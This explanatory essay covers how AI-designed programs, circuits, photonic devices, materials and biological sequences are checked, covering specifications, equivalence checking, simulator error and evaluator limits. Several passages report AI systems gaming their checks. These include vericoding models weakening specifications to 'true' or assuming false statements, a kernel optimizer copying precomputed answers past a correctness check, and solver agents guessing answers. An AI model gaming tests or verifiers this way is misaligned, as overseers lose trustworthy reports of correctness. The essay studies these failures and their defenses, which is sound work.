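Suppose an AI system writes a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers into increasing order. A tester gives it [3, 1, 2], checks that it returns [1, 2, 3], and tries a few thousand other lists. But there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so the tests cover almost none of them. If the routine wrongly drops repeated numbers, random tests will probably miss the error, because only about one in 95 million of these ten-number lists contains a repeat.

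A proof covers every list at once. For example, a routine might build a sorted list by inserting one number at a time in the right place. A list of one number is in order, and inserting another in the right place keeps it in order, so the finished list is in order however long it is. The programming language Dafny automates much of this reasoning. The programmer writes the specification and some hints, and a program called a *verifier* tries to prove each step. Verus does the same for programs in the language Rust.

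The proof still depends on the specification. Write a for the original list and r for the result. An obvious specification is

r[i] ≤ r[j] whenever i < j.

A routine that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Requiring r to be as long as a does not help much, since the routine could return a list of zeros. Requiring the same numbers to appear in both lists, as well as the same length, would still let [2, 2, 1] become [1, 1, 2]. The missing clause is

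count(r, v) = count(a, v) for every number v,

where count(r, v) is how often v occurs in r. Together with the first clause, it leaves exactly one correct result for each list. The verifier can then accept any sorting method that it can prove correct, including one that nobody has used before.

### Using an old design as the specification

Few programs or circuits have such a complete specification. But an engineer who only wants a faster or smaller version of something that works can use the existing version as the specification. *Equivalence checking* means proving that a new program or circuit gives the same output as a trusted old one for every input.

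Consider one column of a circuit that adds binary numbers. It receives two bits, a and b, and a carry k from the column to its right. It must send a carry to the left if at least two of the three are 1. A standard circuit computes

(a AND b) OR ((a XOR b) AND k),

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Suppose an optimizer proposes two smaller circuits. One replaces XOR with the simpler OR, and the other also drops "a AND b".

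| a | b | k | Original | OR for XOR | OR for XOR, without "a AND b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing XOR with OR is safe because the two gates differ only when a and b are both 1, and "a AND b" already makes the output 1 in that case. The smallest circuit is wrong in one of the eight rows, so a tester who tried three rows at random would miss the error five times out of eight.

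A 64-bit adder has at least 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to list in a table. To compare two circuits, an equivalence checker writes a logical formula that is true exactly when their outputs differ. It passes the formula to a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, an input on which the circuits differ. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the circuits are equivalent.

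The new circuit can have any structure, but it must behave the same as the old one. Equivalence checking therefore cannot approve a circuit that does something new, and it requires the new circuit to reproduce any bugs in the old one. It can also be too strict. If an old routine sorts people by surname and keeps those with the same surname in their original order, the checker would reject a faster routine that changes that order, even if nobody cares about it.

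Equivalence is harder to check for software, and no algorithm can decide it for every pair of programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve speeds up encryption code for TPUs, Google's AI chips. A programmer reviews the best version before adding it to the library, because automatically checking that it is equivalent to the original is "currently an unsolved research problem".

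### What have engineers proved about AI-designed circuits?

Adders suit this kind of optimization because designers can arrange them in so many ways. A column generates a carry if g = a AND b is 1, and passes on an incoming carry if p = a XOR b is 1. Two neighbouring columns, with column 1 on the left, act together like one wider column:

G = g₁ OR (p₁ AND g₀), P = p₁ AND p₀.

An adder can combine four columns one after another, which takes three steps, or combine two pairs at the same time and then join them, which takes two. Computing all the carries requires three combining units in the first arrangement and four in the second, so the faster circuit is larger. Wider adders allow far more arrangements.

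In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) at the chip company NVIDIA trained a program to add and remove combining units. After each change, a fixed procedure inserted any missing units, so every design was a working adder. The program's 64-bit adders took up to 30.2% less area than earlier designs of the same speed. The researchers used circuit-design software to estimate area and delay. When they instead optimized a formula that took less computation, the circuits became much worse once the software had worked out their physical details. A search can exploit errors in such a surrogate formula even when every candidate adds correctly.

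Zuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixAgent*, had a language model rearrange the columns and used equivalence checking to verify every adder. In one 64-bit comparison, their adder was the fastest and occupied 938 square micrometres, while the smallest of five rivals occupied 1,045. To make the search manageable, they first optimized only the part that computes the final carry, which cut the number of possible arrangements for 16-bit adders from about 10⁴⁸ to about a million. This restriction has a different purpose from a support constraint, which guards against a wrong score.

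*ARES* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote 24 open-source circuit designs. An equivalence check covered the code that describes each circuit's behaviour. Design software then turned this code into a network of gates, which the researchers tested but did not check for equivalence.

| Circuits | What was proved | What was estimated or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Adders by Roy and colleagues | Correct addition, guaranteed by construction | Area and delay |
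| Adders by Zuo and colleagues | Correct addition, by equivalence checking | Area and delay |
| Circuits in *ARES* | The new code behaves like the old code | The network of gates, power, area and speed |

In 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, but standard design software independently found the same saving. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. The announcement does not explain how engineers verified it. Equivalence checking would be especially useful for a counterintuitive circuit, because reviewers cannot rely on their intuition.

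AI agents are also rewriting the tools that engineers use to design circuits. *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026) describes agents that modify ABC, a program that optimizes and verifies circuits and has millions of lines of code. The agents receive feedback from equivalence checks. These checks are reliable only if the agents cannot edit the checker, because otherwise they could pass by breaking it.

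### How often can AI write verified code?

To certify new software, an AI system usually has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models thousands of specifications. If the verifier rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and tried again, with up to five attempts on most tasks.

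| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

These results are for models from 2025, and models were improving fast. On an older set of Dafny programs that lacked only proofs, the best model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in this study.

Some models produced answers that could pass the verifier without meeting the original specification. Some answers made the verifier assume a false statement, from which it can prove anything. Others replaced the specification with "true", which every program meets. Bursuc and colleagues blocked changes to the specification and searched the answers for such workarounds.

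The researchers inspected a small random sample of successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages.

### What happens when AI also writes the specification?

A system that writes its own specification can make verification easy by specifying very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. About 95% of the accepted programs had no *postcondition*, the part of a specification that says what the result must be. For those programs, the verifier had shown that they would finish running and avoid certain errors, but not that their answers were right. The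 method relied on tests to check the answers, so the mistake is to report 99.1% as a measure of correctness.

Vempaty and colleagues also examined their own system, which requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list but its specification requires only a result of at least zero, the program can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and still be verified. A test can also fail because the test itself or a tool that translates the code is wrong.

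Trivial specifications may be less common than incomplete ones. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written programs that Verus had accepted together with their AI-written specifications. Most of the models were from 2025 or earlier. The researchers checked whether each specification was trivial, tested it against examples of right and wrong results, and compared it with a reference version. About 1.5% of the specifications were trivial, but only 42.3% passed all three checks.

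In one example, a function has to return the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], the function could therefore return [9].

The 42.3% figure probably understates how many specifications were right. More than half of the rejected ones failed only because Verus could not prove that they matched the reference, so they may still have matched it. Some references were also faulty. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious ones and found possible defects in 36. When they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it then matched.

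An error in a program can also carry over into the specification that a model writes for it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on faulty programs. Sometimes a model wrote a specification that matched the faulty program instead of the requirement, so the verifier accepted the error. Such cases made up more than half of all false acceptances, and about 82% for GPT-5.5. The verifier rejected the faulty programs much more often than it accepted them.

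Testing the specification instead of the program can reveal many of these faults. For the sorting routine, a tester can check whether the specification accepts [1, 2, 3] as the result for [3, 1, 2] and rejects an empty list. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes this method for 110 Dafny programs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several postconditions for the same program. The program met all of them, but the tests showed which were wrong.

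Such tests need good examples. *Spec-Harness* (2026) discusses a function that should swap the case of letters. An AI-written specification covered only lower-case letters and allowed any upper-case letter as the result. It would reject "b" becoming "3", but not "b" becoming "Q".

### When tests or timers decide

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems fix faults in real software. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. An unusual but correct repair is particularly at risk of rejection if the test writer had one particular solution in mind, because the tests then act as an unintended support constraint.

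Engineers usually have to measure speed, and an optimizer can exploit the measurement. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that an AI system had sped up programs for graphics processors by 10 to 100 times. Users found that some of these gains were false, and the company acknowledged that the system had bypassed the check for correct answers. If a testing program computes the right answer first and leaves it in memory, a candidate program can quickly copy the answer instead of calculating it. To prevent this, the tester can run each candidate separately, with new inputs and no access to the expected answers.

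Engineers can also restrict the optimizer to choices that affect a program's speed but not its result. AlphaEvolve made one of Google's matrix multiplication programs 23% faster on average by choosing how to divide the matrices into blocks. The program computes the same product however the matrices are divided, so the optimizer could not gain speed by computing something else.

SAT solvers allow exact checks even if nobody can prove the whole program correct. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, had AI agents improve five solvers over 70 rounds. Each new version had to pass two stages before it received a speed score:

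1. It had to compile and solve 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer.
2. It then tried harder formulas with known answers and had to supply a certificate for each result, either values that made the formula true or a proof that none existed.

During the search, 11 versions crashed on some formulas, 4 failed the checks on answers or proofs, and 9 became much slower. The best version solved 347 problems from the 2025 SAT Competition, while the human-designed winner solved 334 on the same computers. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems.

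The researchers did not repeat the search without the verifier, so its exact contribution is unknown. They tried 20 rounds without the written rules that normally guided the agents, of which seven failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some agents tried to predict that a formula had a solution without finding one, and the checks often caught such attempts. Judged on speed alone, a solver that made a lucky guess would have looked excellent. Yu and colleagues also hid the competition's scoring measure from the agents for the first 33 rounds to keep them from looking for ways to game it.

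### What lies outside the specification?

A specification that covers only results does not rule out very slow programs. A sorting routine could meet both clauses of the sorting specification by trying every possible order of a list until it finds the right one. But 20 numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so at a billion orders a second, the routine could take 77 years.

A program can also reveal a secret through the time it takes or the power it uses, which security researchers call a *side channel*. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. The more leading letters are right, the longer it takes. An attacker who can measure this can find the letters one by one, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. A safer version always compares all eight letters. Both versions accept the same passwords,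 so an optimizer that selects for speed would choose the one that stops early, and an equivalence check would allow it.

Physical faults cause a similar problem. Some spacecraft computers store three copies of a value and take a majority vote, so that radiation can corrupt one copy without affecting the result. Without faults, a single copy would give the same output, so an optimizer could remove the other two to save space and still pass the equivalence check, leaving the computer unprotected.

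Users may also need things that nobody has written down. The journalist Cade Metz reports that start-ups and large AI laboratories are trying to verify the world's software with Lean, but points out that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use that software.

### Are familiar designs safer?

A support constraint, which keeps new designs close to existing ones, arguably protects requirements that nobody has stated, even when an exact evaluator checks all the others. Years of use reveal problems that no specification mentioned, and engineers often fix them without recording why. A new design that closely resembles an old one is more likely to keep those fixes, such as a third copy of a value. It is also easier for engineers to review.

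However, a design can look familiar and still lack the property that made the old one safe. The two password checks differ by perhaps one line of code, and the unsafe one compares text in a common way, by stopping at the first difference. A constraint that requires new designs to resemble old ones could allow the unsafe check and exclude an unfamiliar one that leaks nothing. Long use does not reveal every fault either. Bursuc and colleagues cite a serious security flaw that remained for 25 years in Bash, a widely used program for running commands.

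Once engineers know which property matters, they can add it to the specification. A verifier can prove that the steps a program takes do not depend on the password, or that changing any one of the three copies leaves the output the same. The optimizer can then use any structure that has the property. These proofs still rely on assumptions about how the chip behaves physically.

A new design's resemblance to an old one is therefore most useful as evidence about whether it meets requirements nobody has thought of. For software, engineers can often get better evidence by running a new version on a few machines and expanding its use if nothing goes wrong.

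Exact checks can also limit the damage an unfamiliar component could do. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that ranks the machines in Google's data centres when a new job arrives. The scheduler has already excluded machines that are unavailable or too small, so a bad ranking can waste computing capacity but cannot send a job to a machine that can't run it. Google tested the rule on records of past workloads and then introduced it in all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

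Chip makers have fewer such options because they cannot change the circuits in chips they have already sold. They therefore have a stronger reason than software developers to stay close to familiar designs, but only for properties that the equivalence check does not cover.

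## Can a physics simulator stand in for an exact checker?

An equivalence check covers the ones and zeros a circuit computes, but not its heat or power use. To predict physical behaviour, engineers use a *first-principles simulator*, a program that works from physical laws instead of fitting to past examples. It can calculate what a new shape will do even if nobody has built anything like it. But it models an idealized object, and the real one may behave differently.

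### Why physical laws cover unfamiliar shapes

Maxwell's equations describe electric and magnetic fields, including light. Where no current flows, two of them are

ε ∂E/∂t = ∇ × H,

μ₀ ∂H/∂t = −∇ × E.

E and H are the electric and magnetic fields, ε describes how the material at a point responds to an electric field, and μ₀ is a constant. The symbol ∇× denotes how a field circulates around a point. The rate at which the electric field changes at a point therefore depends only on the material there and the magnetic field immediately around it.

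A solver divides space into small cells and time into short steps, then applies the equations to every cell at every step. The design enters the calculation only as a list of the material in each cell, so the solver handles a plain strip and an irregular pattern of holes the same way. A proof checker similarly applies the same rules to each line of any proof.

In *Inverse Design of Integrated Photonic Components for Visible-Light Applications*, Stockinger, Šimić and colleagues (2026) used such a solver to design parts that steer visible light around a chip. Their light splitter started as a random arrangement of two materials. At each step, they ran one simulation with light travelling forwards from the input and another with light travelling backwards from the outputs. Together, these showed whether adding or removing material at each point would improve the design. The same method produced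 a tight bend with small mirror-like structures along its outer edge that keep light from escaping.

### Three errors between the equations and the object

The first source of error is *discretization*, the division of space and time into finite pieces. Suppose an optimizer proposes a splitter that transmits 1.0% more light than the current one, according to a simulation on a coarse grid. An engineer halves the spacing between grid points, and the gain falls to 0.4%. In a *second-order* method, halving the spacing divides the error by four. If G is the gain according to the exact equations and E is the error on the coarse grid, then

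G + E = 1.0,

G + E/4 = 0.4.

Subtracting gives ¾E = 0.6, so E is 0.8 and G is 0.2. Most of the apparent gain was numerical error.

This extrapolation assumes that the error shrinks by a factor of four when the spacing is halved. Square cells represent a slanted edge as a staircase, which can make the error shrink only by half. The same two results would then give G = −0.2, so the new splitter would be worse than the old one. To distinguish the two cases, a third simulation can halve the spacing again. It should give 0.25% if the method is second-order and 0.1% if the error only halves each time.

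Discretization can also change which design the optimizer picks. Suppose another splitter has a true gain of 0.5% and an error of only 0.1% on the coarse grid. It scores 0.6% there, so it ranks below the design that scores 1.0%. On the finer grid, it ranks first, with about 0.53% against the other design's 0.4%. But the finer grid has eight times as many cells and usually needs twice as many time steps, so each simulation takes about 16 times as much computing. Engineers therefore often search on a coarse grid and recheck only the leading designs. In this example, keeping only the top design from the coarse grid would discard the better one.

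A finer grid brings the result closer to what the equations predict, but the equations may omit or approximate some of the physics. Stockinger and colleagues assumed that each material bends light of every colour equally, which is not quite true. They therefore repeated the simulations in two other solvers that included the variation with colour, and found excellent agreement.

The third error comes from manufacturing, because the solver simulates the shape as drawn, while etching can round corners and shift edges. *End-to-End Physical Design Automation Flow for Yield-Optimized Inverse-Designed Large-Scale Electronic-Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2026) warns that a tiny error in a sensitive spot can ruin a device that otherwise closely matches its drawing. Stockinger and colleagues allowed no feature smaller than 100 nanometres. For most of their devices, software corrected parts that broke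 the manufacturing rules and then optimized the design again. These rules limit the optimizer to shapes that a factory can make, whether or not they resemble earlier designs.

### Optimizers that exploited missing physics

In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims described virtual creatures that he had evolved in a physics simulation. He built them from blocks, kept the best swimmers, walkers and jumpers, and varied them to produce the next generation. Some creatures swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very fast.

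The simulator calculated movement in steps that were too long for such fast twitching. The error is easy to calculate for a weight that swings back and forth on a spring. With the simple method Sims used, each time step multiplies the weight's energy by

1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight swings. In reality, the energy stays the same. If ωh is 0.01, a hundred steps add only about 1% to the energy. If the weight swings 30 times as fast, each step adds 9%, and a hundred steps multiply the energy by more than 5,000.

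Other creatures knocked two corners of their bodies together, and a fault in the collision code threw them into the air. Sims corrected these faults, and evolution then produced creatures that moved in physically possible ways. Restricting the allowed body shapes would not have been a reliable fix, because even a creature with an ordinary body could gain energy by twitching.

An optimizer can use physics that the designer's description leaves out. In 1996, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a low tone from a high one, testing every candidate on the chip itself. The final circuit worked, but its digital diagram did not show how. Some cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he disabled them.

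An equivalence check based on the diagram would have allowed an engineer to remove those cells. The circuit also performed worse on another part of the chip and outside a narrow range of temperatures. Thompson's physical test was accurate for one part of one chip under the conditions in his laboratory, but the optimizer was not selecting for circuits that would work elsewhere.

### What happened when engineers built the designs?

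In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) designed a filter that passes low radio frequencies and blocks high ones. They divided a small circuit board into 13 × 13 squares, each either metal or empty, which allows about 7 × 10⁵⁰ layouts. They simulated 100,000 random layouts, added rotated and mirrored copies, and trained a surrogate model on the results. An evolutionary search then used the surrogate to find a layout.

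The finished filter passed at least 92% of the power at frequencies up to 7 gigahertz and less than 1% above 9.5 gigahertz. Zhou and colleagues report "excellent agreement" between simulation and measurement. They also scanned the electric field above the board and found that part of the odd-looking pattern worked like a conventional transmission line, although the optimizer had not been programmed to include one.

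The surrogate's training data did not come from past human designs. A solver can simulate random layouts as easily as conventional ones, so engineers can choose which layouts the training data covers, though they cannot cover every possible layout. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes a similar search over 2²²⁵ layouts, with a surrogate trained on about 75,000 simulated circuits and their altered copies.

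Optical devices have much finer details, and their measured performance matches simulations less consistently. In *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a device that separates two infrared wavelengths. At 1,550 nanometres, the solver predicted that 83% of the light would get through, and they measured 87%. At 1,310 nanometres, it predicted 92%, but they measured only 51%.

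They then made versions in which they filled in an area of 0.03 square micrometres, about three times the smallest square the design allowed. They did this in three places that a surrogate had identified as sensitive and in one that it had not. The table gives the additional loss of light at 1,550 nanometres, compared with the original device:

| Place filled in | Simulated additional loss | Measured additional loss |
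|---|---|---|
| Not sensitive | 3% | 7% |
| Sensitive region 1 | 11% | 6% |
| Sensitive region 2 | 29% | 57% |
| Sensitive region 3 | 8% | 42% |

Park and colleagues suggest that rough edges, distortions from etching and reflections where light enters the chip made some losses larger than predicted. They conclude that the measured losses put the regions in the same order as the solver did. That is true at 1,310 nanometres, but at 1,550 the solver ranked region 1 as the second most damaging to fill in, and it was the least damaging when measured. An optimizer that relied on the solver to choose between similar designs could therefore choose the wrong one.

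One remedy is to simulate the manufacturing errors too. *Inverse-designed photonic interfaces beyond eigenmode expansion limits* (2026) also found a discrepancy between simulation and measurement. To look for the cause, the researchers examined how the design performed when its edges moved in or out by 43 nanometres, and found it robust. An optimizer can include such variations in its score, so that it selects designs that still work when manufactured with small errors.

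### Are materials that are stable on paper real?

Chemists can also use physical laws to look for new materials. A crystal is stable if no other arrangement of the same atoms, including a mixture of substances, has lower energy. Calculating these energies exactly from quantum mechanics is far too slow, so chemists use an approximation called density functional theory.

Suppose a proposed crystal has a calculated energy of −50 units per atom and the best known alternative has −40. The crystal appears stable by 10 units, but that verdict may be wrong if the calculation is off by 20 or if nobody has considered an alternative with an energy of −60.

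*Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) found that switching from one common version of the approximation to another reversed the stability verdict for 13.0% of the materials proposed by GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, and for 14.9% of the entries in an established database. When the comparison accounted for differences in composition, reversals were slightly more common for GNoME's materials than for known ones. This kind of error is therefore common for both known and new materials.

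GNoME identified more than 2.2 million new structures as stable, according to *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025). Many were far from known chemistry. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) reports that only 3.6% of a public sample of 5,000 used a set of elements that also occurs in a crystal recorded since 1980, though the sample may not represent the whole collection. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found 17 GNoME structures that experimenters had recently made, but nobody has tried to make most of the others.

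A calculated crystal has every atom in a fixed place at absolute zero, but in a real sample similar elements may swap places. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) examined 23 GNoME structures that had failed a plausibility test and contained similar elements. In 18 of them, different arrangements of those elements had almost the same energy, so heat could scramble the predicted order even below room temperature. This was true of none of ten crystals known from experiments.

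The same issue led to a dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials were new. They considered about two thirds to be known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) looked at 35 GNoME crystals that A-Lab had reported making and found previously published disordered versions of 22 of them.

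A-Lab's developers have since revised their count to 36 of 57. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that their correction lists four more results as inconclusive and describes the materials only as new to the system that predicted them. The correction also counts partly disordered versions as successes. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about what counts as making a new material, which an energy calculation cannot settle.

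Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, used a stricter definition. They chose 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable and tried to make each by melting its elements together. Only eight formed a predicted structure or a closely related one. Of those eight, other researchers had already reported three, and three were new compounds in the strictest sense. In many of the failures, the elements mixed at random or separated into several substances. Some of these compounds might still form by another method.

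Of 31 compounds that appeared in more than one of the databases, 14 were stable according to one database and unstable according to another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three criteria would have identified the successes much better: the compound had to be below the stability limit in one particular database, its atoms had to settle back into place after a small displacement, and a neural network had to give it a low probability of disorder. Eleven compounds met all three criteria and eight of them formed, while none of the other 23 did. The researchers drew these criteria from the same experiments they used to test them, so the criteria still need a trial on new compounds. The neural network compensates for the missing effect of temperature, but it was trained on materials that people have already made, which makes the prediction depend on past examples again.

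In earlier experiments, one group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a family that chemists understand well, while another made none of 15 from chemical systems with no known compounds of that type. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, but many of the successful predictions also had a large margin of stability, which left more room for error in the calculated energies.

### Does rechecking with a solver remove the need for a support constraint?

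Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2026) combined a support constraint with a solver in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*. They first ran 150,000 wing simulations in Tornado, a program that calculates airflow around a wing, and trained five neural networks on the results. The support constraint excluded any wing whose average distance from its 20 nearest training examples was too large.

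Fath Lipaei and colleagues then used the networks to assess 16,384 new wings at three speeds, and 2,998 met all the requirements. They selected 20 of these, fixed their choice, and ran 60 new Tornado simulations, one for each wing at each speed. All 60 met the requirements. The largest error in lift was 2.4% of the glider's weight, within the permitted 5%.

The networks' uncertainty estimates were much less reliable. The nominal 95% ranges contained all 14 relevant quantities in only 10 of the 60 simulations. After the researchers used a separate set of examples to widen the ranges, the new ranges contained all 14 in 58 simulations.

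Without the support constraint, 3,077 wings would have been acceptable instead of 2,998. The researchers did not simulate the additional 79, but doing so at all three speeds would take only 237 runs, compared with the original 150,000. They could then discard any wing that failed in Tornado. In the two-term bound on the loss from a constraint, this check replaces the surrogate's error with Tornado's for every wing they accept. They could therefore relax the constraint without trusting the surrogate outside its data.

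Even the 79 wings stay within the ranges of span, sweep and other measurements that the training data cover, so this study cannot show the gain from going beyond those ranges. The wing with the least drag had a span of 19.86 metres, close to the 20-metre maximum, which suggests the optimizer would produce longer wings if the maximum were higher.

Tornado could simulate them, but it ignores the air's viscosity, so its drag figure leaves out friction. For the 19.86-metre wing, Tornado gives an average drag of about 27 newtons on a glider weighing 5,886 newtons. Fath Lipaei and colleagues make clear that this is not the total drag. If it were, the glider would travel over 200 metres for each metre it descends, while the best real gliders manage about 70. But an optimizer that minimized Tornado's figure would not account for the friction on a larger wing. The limit on span therefore also restricts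 how far the optimizer can exploit this omission, although nobody chose the limit for that purpose.

A better safeguard would be a limit based on what the simulator leaves out. Each simulator has a validated domain too:

| Simulator | Conditions it represents well | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell solver | Materials with known properties, and shapes that the grid and the factory can reproduce | Rough edges, details that are too fine |
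| Density functional theory, as used for stability | Ordered crystals at absolute zero, with all the important alternatives included | Heat, disorder, missing alternatives |
| Tornado | Slow air that follows the wing's surface | Friction, stall |

These domains depend on physical conditions instead of resemblance to past designs. Tornado's domain can include a strangely shaped wing if air flows smoothly over it, but excludes an ordinary wing tilted so steeply that it stalls. An engineer can therefore require smooth airflow instead of requiring new wings to resemble old ones.

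That requirement is harder to check than distance from the data. Tornado assumes that the air follows the wing, so it returns a lift figure even for a wing that would stall. Confirming that assumption requires a simulation that includes viscosity or a wind tunnel test. Fath Lipaei and colleagues did neither, so their 60 successful runs show that the surrogate reproduces Tornado's results, not that the wings would fly as predicted.

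## Why does biology have no exact evaluator, and what does that cost?

A few biological problems are small enough for an exact evaluator. Biologists have measured how strongly various human transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off, bind to every possible DNA sequence of eight letters. Trabucco and colleagues took one of their test problems from this survey. There are only 65,536 sequences, so when an optimizer proposes one, a program looks up its score in a table.

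*Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (2022) calls this evaluator exact because the table contains a score for every possible sequence. But the scores come from one kind of laboratory test and include some measurement error. A transcription factor may also bind differently in a living cell, where other proteins compete for the same DNA.

Each extra letter makes the table four times longer, and a complete table for proteins is impossible. A protein is a chain of units called *residues*, which come in 20 kinds, so a chain of 100 residues has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. Measuring a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶.

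### Why can't a simulator judge the rest?

Cells obey the same physical laws as aircraft wings and light splitters, but a program that simulates every atom is far too slow. Chemical bonds vibrate so fast that the program has to use time steps of about two quadrillionths of a second. Longer steps would cause errors like those that let Sims's creatures swim by twitching. Simulating one second of a protein's motion therefore takes 5 × 10¹⁴ steps. A computer running 5,000 steps a second would need about 3,000 years.

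Simulating whole molecules instead of atoms is much faster. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the full life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome researchers had cut down to little more than the genes it needs. In 50 runs, the average time between divisions was within about two minutes of the measured 105 minutes, according to ScienceBlog. One cycle took six days to compute, about 80 times as long as the real cell takes, according to Particle News' *Researchers deliver 4D whole cell simulation*.

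The simulation also has to work around gaps in biological knowledge. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* reports that a closely related bacterium has 438 proteins, nearly all essential, and that about 15% of them have unknown functions. Thornburg and colleagues treated the products of unknown genes as inert spheres. They also added an artificial force to push the two copies of the chromosome apart, because biologists don't know how the real cell separates them.

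According to the University of Illinois, the team repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments. Its accuracy for the normal cell is therefore weak evidence that it would correctly predict the effects of adding a new gene or a drug. A Maxwell solver can handle a strange shape because it has the complete rule for every point in space, but the cell simulation lacks some of the rules that govern the cell.

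Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the same change to a gene can have different effects in different types of cell. When researchers reduced the activity of single genes, a median of 102 other genes changed significantly in cells from a brain tumour, compared with 25 and 32 in two other types of cell, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report. An evaluator would therefore need to account for how each type of cell works, as well as what the gene does.

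Even a perfect model of a cell would not show whether a drug works. A drug for a lung disease should help the patient breathe more easily and live longer, which depends on the lungs, liver, immune system and any other medicines the patient takes. A molecule can block exactly the intended protein and still harm the patient or do nothing useful. About 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials because they don't work well enough or have unintended effects, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

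Some researchers hope to get around these obstacles with machine learning. In Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026), GenBio AI co-founder Eric Xing says he wants to connect models of DNA, proteins, cells and tissues into "a simulator of biology". Such a system would be a learned world model, so its value for new designs would depend on how well it predicts cases outside its training data.

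### When one learned model grades another

Developers of optimizers face the same problem when they test their methods. Many score new designs with a second learned model, as *Design-Bench* does for superconductors and drug molecules.

*Design-Bench* also has a table covering all 1,048,576 ten-letter DNA sequences. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023) explains that a neural network produced the numbers. The table records the network's predictions exactly, but these may differ from how strongly the DNA binds.

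For a protein that glows green, Trabucco and colleagues trained the evaluator on 56,086 measured variants and gave the optimizer 5,000 of them, all of middling brightness. The protein has 237 residues and about 10³⁰⁸ possible sequences, so the evaluator has to extrapolate too. *GROOT* (2024) left out four *Design-Bench* tasks, including the ten-letter one, because of evaluators it describes as "highly inaccurate, noisy".

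### Do models of cells work outside their data?

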